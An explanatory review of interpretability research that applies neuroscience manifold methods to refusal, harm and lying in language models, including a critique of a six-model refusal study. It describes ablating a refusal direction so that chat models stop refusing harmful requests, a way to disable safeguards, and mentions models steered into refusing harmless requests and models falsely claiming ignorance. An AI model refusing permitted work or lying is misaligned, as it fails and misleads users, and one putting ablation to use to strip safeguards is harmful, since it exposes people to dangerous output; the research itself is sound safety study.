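# Neural manifold methods from neuroscience applied to refusal, deception and harm in language models

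## Neural populations, model activations and the behaviors in question

A neural manifold is the set of states that a population of neurons takes up under given conditions, treated as a shape in a space with one axis for each neuron. Neuroscientists use the idea to analyze recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Since the early 2000s they have developed measures of how many dimensions such a shape fills, how sharply it bends, how far it lies from another shape, and whether a flat boundary can separate the two. Large language models turn every input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have begun to apply the same measures to them. Much of that work concerns safety. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and they want to know what inside a model produces a refusal, how the model represents the harmfulness of a request, and whether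 its internal state differs when it asserts something false.

### From single neurons to populations

For decades, neuroscientists studied the brain largely one cell at a time. Techniques that emerged in the 1950s let them record a single neuron in a living animal, and they usually plotted the results as a tuning curve, which shows how strongly the neuron fires as some feature of the world changes. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, credit this approach with some of the field's best-known discoveries, including cells in the visual cortex that respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle and "place cells" in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

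Labeling individual neurons worked less well in motor cortex and in areas that combine information from several senses. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, some motor neurons follow the path and speed of a movement, others follow muscle force, and the match between a cell's firing and the movement can drift over time. Many cells respond to several features at once, such as color and shape, so no single label fits them. Meanwhile, recording equipment improved, and the number of neurons that researchers can record together has doubled about every seven years since 1960, according to *From calcium imaging to graph topology*. Researchers could then study what information a group's joint activity carries that no single neuron's activity does.

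The same motor neurons are active while an animal prepares to reach and while it reaches, yet the arm stays still during preparation. Older theories explained this with a threshold, or a gate in the spinal cord. In 2014 Matthew Kaufman and colleagues found that the population's activity changes along some directions during preparation and along others, at right angles to the first, during movement. A downstream area that responds only to activity along the movement directions would receive no signal until the reach begins. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* counts this finding among the first successes of the population view. A list of tuning curves could not have revealed it, because the same cells are active in both phases.

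An experimenter can represent a recording geometrically by counting each neuron's spikes in short windows of time, say a tenth of a second each. With 100 neurons, each window gives 100 numbers, which are the coordinates of one point in a 100-dimensional space. An hour of recording gives a cloud of 36,000 points.

Head direction is the simplest case. Certain neurons in the rodent brain each fire most when the head points at a particular angle. As the animal turns, activity passes smoothly from the cells that prefer one angle to the cells that prefer the next, and after a full turn the population is back where it started. The angle alone determines the activity of every cell, so the points representing population activity have to lie on a closed loop however many neurons the experimenter records. Rubin and colleagues took published recordings from two head-direction areas in foraging mice,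 ran an algorithm that searches for low-dimensional structure, and recovered the loop without using any information about behavior. The loop also appeared in REM sleep, when the system is disconnected from the outside world, so current sensory input cannot be what maintains it. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports the same loop in newer recordings, and a point's position along it again gave the direction of the waking animal's head.

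Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, define a neural manifold as the collective states that are possible for a population of neurons given the constraints on its circuit. Some constraints are intrinsic, such as which neurons connect to which, and others are extrinsic, such as the behavior the animal is engaged in. A single recording can't establish which states are possible, because it shows only the states that occurred, and their range may be small just because the animal was given one easy task. Finding out whether other states were possible requires an intervention. Sadtler and colleagues used a brain-computer interface, which lets the experimenter choose how neural activity converts into behavior, and found that the manifold limited how monkeys could change their neural activity. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, which describes that experiment,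 also sets out three conditions for using the word: activity stays on a surface, the surface is smooth, and it has fewer dimensions of its own than the population has neurons. Work on language models often uses the term more loosely, for whatever set of states a layer takes up.

Even in neuroscience, finding the wiring behind a given manifold remains difficult, as Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) observe in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*. They suggest that causal tests of theories about cognition will need the wiring and the geometry together.

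### Activations in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard design, looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running list that belongs to each token. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back:

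stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + output of layer ℓ

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting list and everything the layers so far have added. One part of each layer, attention, moves information from one token's stream into another's, so the state at the end of a question can depend on the whole question. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

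An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A 50-token prompt run through 32 layers produces 1,600 activations, and a researcher has to choose which to study. Many choose those at the last token, which can contain information from every token before it.

A neuron in a brain recording corresponds to one coordinate of a language model's activation, a stimulus to a prompt, and a brain area to a layer. Neuroscientists show an animal the same stimulus on many trials, and language model researchers similarly repeat or paraphrase a prompt. Both end up with a table that has a row for each stimulus or prompt and a column for each neuron or coordinate, and analysis software works the same way on either table. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from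 Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) ran one estimator on tables from mouse, macaque and human brains and from the language model Llama 3.

Neurons correspond only loosely to the coordinates of a model's activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the model's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same behavior, so a single coordinate need not mean anything on its own. This matters little for population methods, because a rotation preserves distances, angles and total variance. Repeated trials have an even weaker counterpart in language models, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, whereas a model that reads the same text twice computes essentially the same activations. Paraphrasing the text introduces variation, but that variation comes from changing the stimulus.

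Still, some of the shapes are very similar. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives examples of language models in which the days of the week and the months of the year form closed loops, much as head direction does in mice. Neighboring months, including December and January, appear in similar contexts, and training pushes the model to capture that pattern.

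The borrowing from neuroscience was partly deliberate. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made representations the basic unit of analysis for language models. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) traces the inspiration for this to the "Hopfieldian" school in neuroscience, which explains cognition through the space of population states, whereas an older school focused on specific neurons and their connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the same school for AI researchers. It also explains that random projections preserve some of the distances between stimuli, so even brain scanners that combine signals from many thousands of neurons can recover part of the geometry. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems using only the distances between the same items in each.

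### Counting dimensions

Many of these measurements begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Here the points are the activations for a set of prompts, with their average subtracted to center the cloud at the origin. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector, written λ, is the variance of the cloud along that direction.

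The participation ratio turns the list of eigenvalues into one effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the square of their sum is 36 and the sum of their squares is 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but so unevenly that it counts as two. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1. Chun and colleagues describe the measure as a soft count, since an extra direction with little variance barely changes it. Adding a fourth eigenvalue of 0.01 to the example raises the strict number of dimensions from three to four, but raises the participation ratio only to about 2.007.

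The participation ratio is a single number, so it leaves out much about shape. Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, give the example of two populations with eigenvalues 7, 7, 1 and 9, 3, 3. Both have a participation ratio of 25/11, about 2.27, though the first cloud is a flat disc and the second is closer to a cigar. Refused and accepted prompts could likewise have the same participation ratio even if the model arranged them differently.

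Sample size is a bigger problem in practice. Any 50 points, once centered, span at most 49 dimensions, and estimates are biased low well before they reach that limit. The denominator of the ratio can be written as an average of squared similarities over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. These self-pairs have high similarity and make up a large share of the total in a small sample, so the denominator is too large and the estimated dimension too small. Chun and colleagues remove the bias by averaging only over distinct prompts and distinct neurons. When they gave Llama 3 about 48 of the 483 available sentences per language, the usual formula gave values well below the corrected ones, though it preserved the overall rise and fall of dimension across layers. A study that compares 50 refusals with 500 ordinary answers could therefore find a lower dimension for refusals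 only because it has fewer of them.

When activity lies on a curved surface, it can occupy more flat dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. A perfect circle has equal variance along two axes, so its participation ratio is 2, yet one angle is enough to locate a point on it. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, distinguishes the number of recorded neurons, the number of flat dimensions the activity occupies, and the number of coordinates needed on the surface itself. For rat grid cells, which help the animal navigate, recordings of more than 100 neurons show activity that occupies about six flat dimensions but needs only two coordinates, because it lies on the surface of a doughnut. Perich advises against arguing over which number is the true dimension. PCA and the participation ratio measure the number of flat dimensions, while estimators of intrinsic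 dimension try to estimate the number of coordinates on the surface.

### Reading and changing activations

A participation ratio describes a cloud of points as a whole and doesn't depend on what the points represent. Researchers usually fit a linear probe to test whether activations carry information about a particular property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights using examples that people have labeled.

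An even simpler method, which needs no fitting, takes the average activation for prompts that have some property and subtracts the average for prompts that lack it. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, call this difference of class means the standard way to extract a direction for a behavior, and rescale it to length one. If harmful prompts average (3, 1) in a two-dimensional toy space and harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). The method ignores how widely each class scatters around its average. A fitted probe can take the scatter into account, which sometimes helps and sometimes makes it fit quirks of the training examples.

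The usual score for either detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, then five of the six harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC on new data and still misclassify many examples if all the scores have shifted and the old threshold no longer falls between the classes.

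Detecting information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* notes the same problem in neuroscience, where experimenters have often decoded a variable from a brain area without knowing whether the brain uses it there. Testing for use requires changing the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes only the component along that direction. In the toy space, an activation of (4, 2) becomes (6, 2) after steering by two units along (1, 0), and (0, 2) after ablation. If ablation weakens a behavior, the behavior depended on that component, at least for the prompts tested. If steering produces the behavior, the component is enough to trigger it. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied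 both tests to refusal. Ablating the component made chat models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

Interventions can also mislead, because they may push a model into states it never reaches on its own. Goodfire trained a small model to predict images of a car in a valley and found that the model stored the car's position along a curve in activation space. Shifting activations along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills, but shifting them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump to another place. A change in behavior after steering is weaker evidence when the output has also become incoherent.

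### Harm, recognition, refusal and lying

Research on these behaviors regularly conflates four things. A request can be harmful by the standard of whoever labels it. The model can represent the request as harmful in its activations. It can refuse the request in its output. It can also assert something that it represents as false, which is what lying means here. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process is harmless, but a model may still refuse to answer it.

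Harm and refusal usually occur together, so a direction computed from refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones could be tracking either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by adding harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, then comparing them with the ordinary cases. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful instructions tended to lie closer to refused harmful ones, which suggests grouping by harm. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that end the complete input, they tended to lie closer to accepted harmless ones, which suggests grouping by refusal.

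Clusters are only correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a steering test. Steering a harmless instruction along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes the model refuse, so refusal can't be used to distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" for a harmful prompt and "No" for a harmless one, so recognizing harm should lead it to agree rather than refuse. Steering harmless instructions along the harm direction flipped the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

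The flip is good evidence that the harm direction is something other than a push toward refusing. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret, because a push toward refusing might also produce "No", however the model judges the prompt. Either way, the two directions behave differently, and Chua and colleagues found separable harm and refusal directions in five model families. The degree of separation depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are closest around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, so a study of a single middle layer could easily mistake them for one direction. Motor neurons similarly prepare and execute a reach along different directions, though nobody has shown that the resemblance goes beyond geometry.

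Showing that a model lied requires evidence about both what it represents and what it asserts. A model that names the wrong capital because its training text was wrong has made a mistake rather than lied. A model that reads a false sentence in a prompt may represent it as false without asserting anything. *Representation Engineering* makes a related distinction by classing truthfulness as a concept and lying as a function, its term for a process. A probe that separates true from false sentences is therefore not yet a lie detector. Refusal and lying can also overlap, as when a model responds to a dangerous question by falsely claiming not to know the answer.

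### What each case has to establish

Anyone who claims that a tool from neuroscience explains one of these behaviors has to establish what the tool measures, whether the behavior depends on what it measures, and whether a simpler method would have done as well.

When two features vary together, it is easy to mistake one for the other. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) imagine an experimenter who looks for the brain's representation of ripeness by showing people apples of a variety that is red when ripe and green when not. A response to color will then look like a response to ripeness. Adding a variety that can be green and ripe solves the problem because color and ripeness then vary independently. Prompt collections have the same problem. Chua and colleagues, for example, compute their directions from 300 harmful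 prompts from one collection and 300 harmless prompts from another, and the two collections may differ in length, topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for a representation by whether the response carries information about the feature, varies with little else, and stays the same when other features change. A high AUROC on a single dataset is mainly evidence of the first.

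Pohl and colleagues use the term functionality for whether later processing makes use of a response, and this criterion covers whether the behavior depends on the measured quantity. It is easier to test in language models than in brains, since a researcher can ablate or steer any direction and run the same prompt again. It is much less obvious how to intervene on a participation ratio, because that requires changing the dimension of a cloud of activations while holding everything else about it fixed. For this reason, many geometric findings show only correlation.

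The comparison most often missing is with simpler methods, which perform well. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of harmful prompts from little more than the clusters described above. With the model Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful prompts. Any subtler measure of the same activations, such as manifold capacity (how many categories a flat boundary can separate per available dimension), has to improve on this simple detector or explain something about the model that the detector cannot.

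## Refusal in six small models, mapped with dimensionality reduction

*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on language models designed like a brain study. The researchers work in pattern recognition and neuroscience labs in Erlangen, Germany. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to six chat models, recorded the activations, and found a difference between the two sets in every model. They also concluded that refusal is nonlinear, and so more complicated than the single direction that Arditi and colleagues had reported. The evidence for this second conclusion is much weaker, because the way the plotting methods work can explain most of it.

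Hildebrandt and colleagues studied two models from each of three families: Llama 3.2 from Meta, Qwen2 from Alibaba, and Bloom from the research collaboration BigScience. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, 16 to 30 layers, and activations of 896 to 3,072 numbers. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday requests, and an equal number of harmful ones came from a collection other researchers had built to test attacks on chat models. Hildebrandt and colleagues put each instruction in a chat format and recorded the residual stream at the last token twice per layer, after attention and after the rest of the layer's computation, so a 28-layer model produced 56 clouds of points. They then compressed the clouds with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and scored how well the harmful and harmless points separated.

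### Scoring the separation

The score is the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), which two of the same researchers had helped to introduce in Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*. It first rescales each coordinate by subtracting the mean and dividing by twice the standard deviation. For two classes of points with D coordinates, the score is then

GDV = (average distance within a class − average distance between classes) / √D

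Two completely overlapping classes score 0, and strongly separated ones score about −1.

Suppose there is only one coordinate, with two harmless prompts at 1 and 3 and two harmful ones at 7 and 9. The standard deviation is about 3.16, and the GDV divides every distance by twice that, or 6.32. The average distance is then 0.32 within a class and 0.95 between classes, which gives a GDV of −0.63. If both harmless prompts move to 1 and both harmful ones to 9, the GDV falls to −1. Yet a threshold at 5 classifies all four prompts correctly in both cases. Making the classes more compact can therefore improve the GDV a great deal even when a classifier already makes no errors.

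The same is true in a more realistic example from Schilling and colleagues, with two round clusters whose centers were about seven standard deviations apart. A straight line could separate them with fewer than one point in a thousand on the wrong side, but the GDV was only −0.72.

For each model and method, Hildebrandt and colleagues report the lowest score and the layer where it occurred:

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
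|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 (layer 12 of 16) | −0.62 (layer 9) | −0.69 (layer 16) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 (layer 24 of 28) | −0.60 (layer 11) | −0.80 (layer 15) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 (layer 1 of 24) | −0.73 (layer 5) | −0.87 (layer 5) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 (layer 4 of 28) | −0.71 (layer 2) | −0.89 (layer 18) |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 (layer 5 of 24) | −0.60 (layer 23) | −0.65 (layer 22) |
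| Bloom-3B | −0.40 (layer 6 of 30) | −0.63 (layer 28) | −0.66 (layer 25) |

The nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, gave clearer separation than PCA, a linear method, in all six models. The argument that refusal is nonlinear rests mainly on this comparison. Hildebrandt and colleagues also report that the UMAP and t-SNE plots changed shape from layer to layer and sometimes broke into sub-clusters. At layer 11 of Qwen2-1.5B, for example, the harmful instructions formed several groups, which might correspond to different kinds of harm.

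### What t-SNE and UMAP do to distances

PCA projects the cloud of points linearly onto fewer dimensions. It can hide structure in the directions it discards, but it does not bend or stretch the directions it keeps. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point near its original neighbors, and they distort other distances to do so.

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight that depends on the distance d between them,

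weight = exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

and divides by the sum of all the weights. Close points get a high probability and distant ones almost none. The algorithm chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbors, whether it sits in a crowded region or an empty one. The user sets that number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then shifts the points around a flat page until probabilities computed from their positions there match the original ones as closely as possible.

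The adjustable width can make t-SNE plots misleading. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. They also found that distances between well-separated clusters may mean nothing, and that at a very low perplexity 500 points of random noise appeared to form clusters. This matters here because the GDV measures the size of clusters and the distance between them.

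In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with hardly any clustering. Their argument starts from the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. The addition multiplies each weight for point i by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, suppose two clusters have distances of 1 within each cluster and 2 between them. Adding 96 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, makes them 97 and 100, so the distances themselves become 9.85 and 10. The clusters have almost vanished, but t-SNE would draw the same picture as before.

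Adding a constant to all squared distances is the same as moving each point some distance in its own direction, at right angles to everything else. Something similar can happen in real activations, because their thousands of coordinates contain a lot of variation that is specific to one prompt.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the points as if linked ones attracted each other and all others repelled. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), its attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact. In *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, Damrich, Böhm and Hamprecht (2022) traced the tighter clusters to a distortion caused by how UMAP optimizes its layout. On this basis alone, one would expect UMAP to have the best GDV, followed by t-SNE and then PCA, and all six models show that order.

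UMAP's settings also affect how separate clusters look. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, in the UMAP documentation, shows with handwritten digits that reducing the minimum distance between points and enlarging the neighborhood makes clusters tighter and the gaps between them wider. UMAP can also split one cluster into several, so the sub-clusters in Qwen2-1.5B may be types of harm or artifacts of the method. Hildebrandt and colleagues don't report their settings or whether the sub-clusters matched any categories of request.

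The plots still have some value. The standard form of each method doesn't use labels to place the points, so harmful and harmless prompts can land in separate clusters only if most prompts have neighbors of their own kind. Nonlinear methods can also recover structure that PCA misses. On the digits, a clustering algorithm assigned 17% of the images to a cluster after PCA reduced them to 50 dimensions and 99% after UMAP reduced them to two, and the UMAP clusters matched the true digits well. But easier clustering doesn't show that the boundary between the groups was curved in the original data.

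### Does better separation mean nonlinear refusal?

The difference between harmful and harmless prompts would be clearly nonlinear if the harmful ones formed a ring around the harmless ones, because only a curved boundary could separate them. A flat boundary is enough for compact clusters that sit side by side, and the UMAP plot that Hildebrandt and colleagues single out, for layer 18 of Qwen2-1.5B, has two distinct, compact clusters. Sub-clusters don't show that refusal is nonlinear either. Several groups of harmful prompts can lie in different directions from the harmless ones and still fit inside a flat subspace, which would make refusal multidimensional without making it nonlinear.

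The PCA scores are also weaker evidence against a linear account than they seem. PCA ignores the labels, so if the models separate harmful from harmless inputs along the tenth component, a plot of the first two will mix them, even though a linear probe trained on all the coordinates could tell them apart.

Even when the first principal component separates the classes, the GDV can understate the separation. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not say how many components they used to compute the score, but two is usual for a plot. Principal components are uncorrelated, so if the first one splits the classes perfectly, the second will often contain only variation unrelated to harm. The GDV's rescaling then gives that variation as much weight as the split. If the variation follows a bell curve, two classes that a straight line separates without error get a GDV of about −0.45. The best PCA scores in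 the six models run from −0.40 to −0.51. UMAP's axes can be correlated, and two tight clusters on a diagonal score −1. Some of the gap between PCA's −0.44 and UMAP's −0.89 in Qwen2-1.5B could therefore come from how the GDV is calculated.

Schilling and colleagues designed the GDV to measure separation "without projecting the data", partly because projections depend heavily on their settings. Applying the GDV after a projection makes the result depend on those settings again. In a later study of refusal, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) avoided this problem by computing a related cluster score on all 4,096 coordinates and using PCA only for the pictures.

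Another weakness of the comparison is that it uses each method's best layer. For Qwen2-1.5B, the PCA score comes from layer 4 and the UMAP score from layer 18, so the difference between them reflects depth as well as method. Taking the best of 56 scores also favors the method whose scores vary most between layers, and the paper gives no error ranges or repeated runs to show how much of that variation is chance.

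The scores may not measure refusal, because the labels record which collection an instruction came from, not whether the model refused it. Hildebrandt and colleagues report no refusal rates. They chose the last token of the chat format, near where Zhao and colleagues found activations grouping by refusal rather than harm. But if a model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and accepts nearly all the harmless ones, the data can't distinguish refusal from harm. If it often departs from that pattern, the labels are wrong for refusal. The paper also reports no steering or ablation, so it can't show that refusals depend on the separation.

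Later work has nevertheless adopted the stronger reading. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) cites the UMAP plots as demonstrating that refusal activations form a complex manifold. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) cites the study as one reason to add nonlinear classifiers to a detector of harmful prompts, but these beat linear ones on only some models.

A direct test would train a linear probe and a nonlinear one on the original activations instead of relying on the plots. Both probes would use the same layer and training prompts, and they would be compared on new prompts. New prompts are essential because a flat boundary can almost always separate the training prompts when there are fewer of them than coordinates, even if the labels are random. If the nonlinear probe did clearly better on the new prompts, that would be evidence of a curved boundary, but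 there would be no such evidence if the two did equally well.

The prompts would also have to match in wording, since *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts often learn phrasing and trigger words. To study refusal, the researcher would need to label whether the model refused and include harmful prompts it answered and harmless prompts it refused, as Zhao and colleagues did.

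Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran much of the linear half of this test on four larger models. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones in similar words. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of question it had not seen and compared it with classifiers that used only the text. The probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other collections the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. So a linear probe can pick up something about harm beyond the wording, though it also responds to the appearance of harm. The probes worked on base models, which have not had the post-training that turns them into assistants, so harmful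 and harmless prompts can evidently separate in a model that has not been trained to refuse.

### Where the separation peaks

Under PCA, the three model families best separate the two kinds of prompt at different depths. Both Qwen2 models separate them best within the first four layers. Separation in the Bloom models peaks at layers 5 and 6, then declines as the distances within each class grow and the distance between the classes shrinks. In the Llama models, the two kinds of prompt start out mixed and separate gradually, with the best scores at layer 12 of 16 and layer 24 of 28. Hildebrandt and colleagues interpret these profiles as different mechanisms of refusal.

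The early peaks probably have more to do with the wording of the prompts. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, and its accuracy was nearly perfect from the first layer. They caution that the two sets of prompts differed in wording and came from different datasets, and the probe may have detected only those differences that early. A probe for whether the model had refused or answered a harmless task improved more slowly and peaked in the middle layers. Qwen2-0.5B has its best PCA score right after the attention step of its first layer, when the model has done very little computation. Its harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections.

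The profiles also depend on the method. With UMAP, the Bloom models peak near the end, at layers 22 of 24 and 25 of 30, and Qwen2-1.5B peaks at layer 18. The study does establish that activations separate these harmful prompts from these harmless ones in all six models. Under PCA, the depth at which they separate differs by family and is roughly the same for the two sizes within each family, although two models per family is a small sample.

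## How many directions control refusal

The causal dimension of refusal is the number of independent directions along which steering and ablation change refusal. Published estimates range from one to at least five, partly because researchers have counted different things.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing other behavior least. Ablating or adding this direction changed refusal in all 13 models. Adding it made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

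Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic to check whether ablation had damaged the models more generally, and most scores barely changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where accuracy fell consistently. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse, so the drop might be part of ablation's effect on refusal.

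*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* shows that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off in the models tested. The paper calls this result "more of an existence proof". It does not establish whether other directions would do the same, or what this one represents, which could be harm or danger rather than refusal.

### Variance and control

The participation ratio can't show how many directions control a behavior. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first of ten coordinates passes a threshold. Across a set of prompts, this coordinate has a variance of 1, and the other nine, which vary with properties such as topic and length, have a variance of 10 each. The participation ratio is 91²/901, or about 9.2, but changing the first coordinate alone can turn refusal on or off.

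In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both variance and control in the same model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways, such as role-play. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it, and ranked the components of the change by size. With ordinary supervised training, a single component accounted for the change in the first ten layers, and the number needed peaked around layer 20.

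In the later layers, the largest component predicted well whether the model would refuse. Pan and colleagues also linked the sixth-largest component at one layer to recognizing one kind of disguise, and found that removing different small components affected different parts of what the model had learned. A researcher who kept only the components with the most variance could have discarded these small components.

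The small components also influenced the large one. In one example prompt, a component that responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" contributed negatively to the dominant component in a later layer. This suggests that several features of a request combine into something closer to a single decision, though one hand-written prompt is weak evidence.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions that pass the same two tests. They used optimization to find directions by their effect on the model's output, rather than by averaging activations. A direction qualified if adding it produced refusals and ablating it prevented them while leaving the answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged.

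Even when limited to a single direction, the search found one more specific to refusal than the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference of means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the direction the search found lowered it only to 56.7. The difference of means therefore probably includes some features that have little to do with refusal.

The researchers then searched for whole sets of directions in the shape of a cone. A cone contains every direction that one can build from a few basis vectors using weights that are zero or positive:

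r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are both in the subspace the vectors span, but only the first is in the cone, because the second has a negative weight. Negative weights would let part of a direction push the model away from refusing.

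A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and the claim is that all of them control refusal. Testing only the basis vectors would leave the interior unchecked, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 directions drawn at random from each cone. If all 256 had worked, one could be 95% confident that less than about 1.2% of the cone's directions fail. In practice each direction works on some share of the prompts, and the researchers looked at how that share varied across the sample.

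They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In the Qwen2.5 models, the worst directions in the sample became much less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened faster in the smaller models. This may be because smaller models have less room for these directions, since activations have 1,536 coordinates in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the largest. Gemma 2 2B deteriorated markedly at five dimensions, so they used a four-dimensional cone for further experiments on that model. The maximum number of dimensions therefore depends on how many weak directions one is willing to accept.

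A cone also doesn't show that the model makes several separate decisions. For example, a toy model might refuse whenever a prompt's first two coordinates add up to more than 4. A harmful prompt at (3, 3) has a sum of 6, so the model refuses. Ablating the direction (1, 0) moves the prompt to (0, 3), and the model answers. Ablating (0, 1) also makes it answer. Adding 5 units of either direction to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) makes the model refuse. Every direction in the upper right quarter of the plane passes both tests. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its decision depends only on the sum.

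The toy model also suggests why Wollschläger and colleagues found it easier to induce refusal than to prevent it. When they added directions instead of ablating them, nearly all the directions in the Qwen2.5 cones induced refusal, even in the cones with the most dimensions. In the toy model, adding any direction that raises the sum will push it past the threshold if the addition is large enough. Ablation can remove only what is already present along a direction, so ablating a poorly chosen one may leave the sum above 4.

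A failed search can't establish an upper limit on the number of dimensions. If a search finds a five-dimensional cone but no sixth basis vector, the optimization may just have got stuck. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimized all their directions toward the same example refusals and answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that produce other kinds of response. They acknowledge that other regions of activation space might control refusal too.

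### Orthogonal directions that still interact

Since the basis vectors are at right angles, one might expect each to work without affecting the others. This is true at the moment of the intervention. If r and v are at right angles, then removing the component along v leaves the component along r exactly as it was:

r · (x − v(v · x)) = r · x, because r · v = 0

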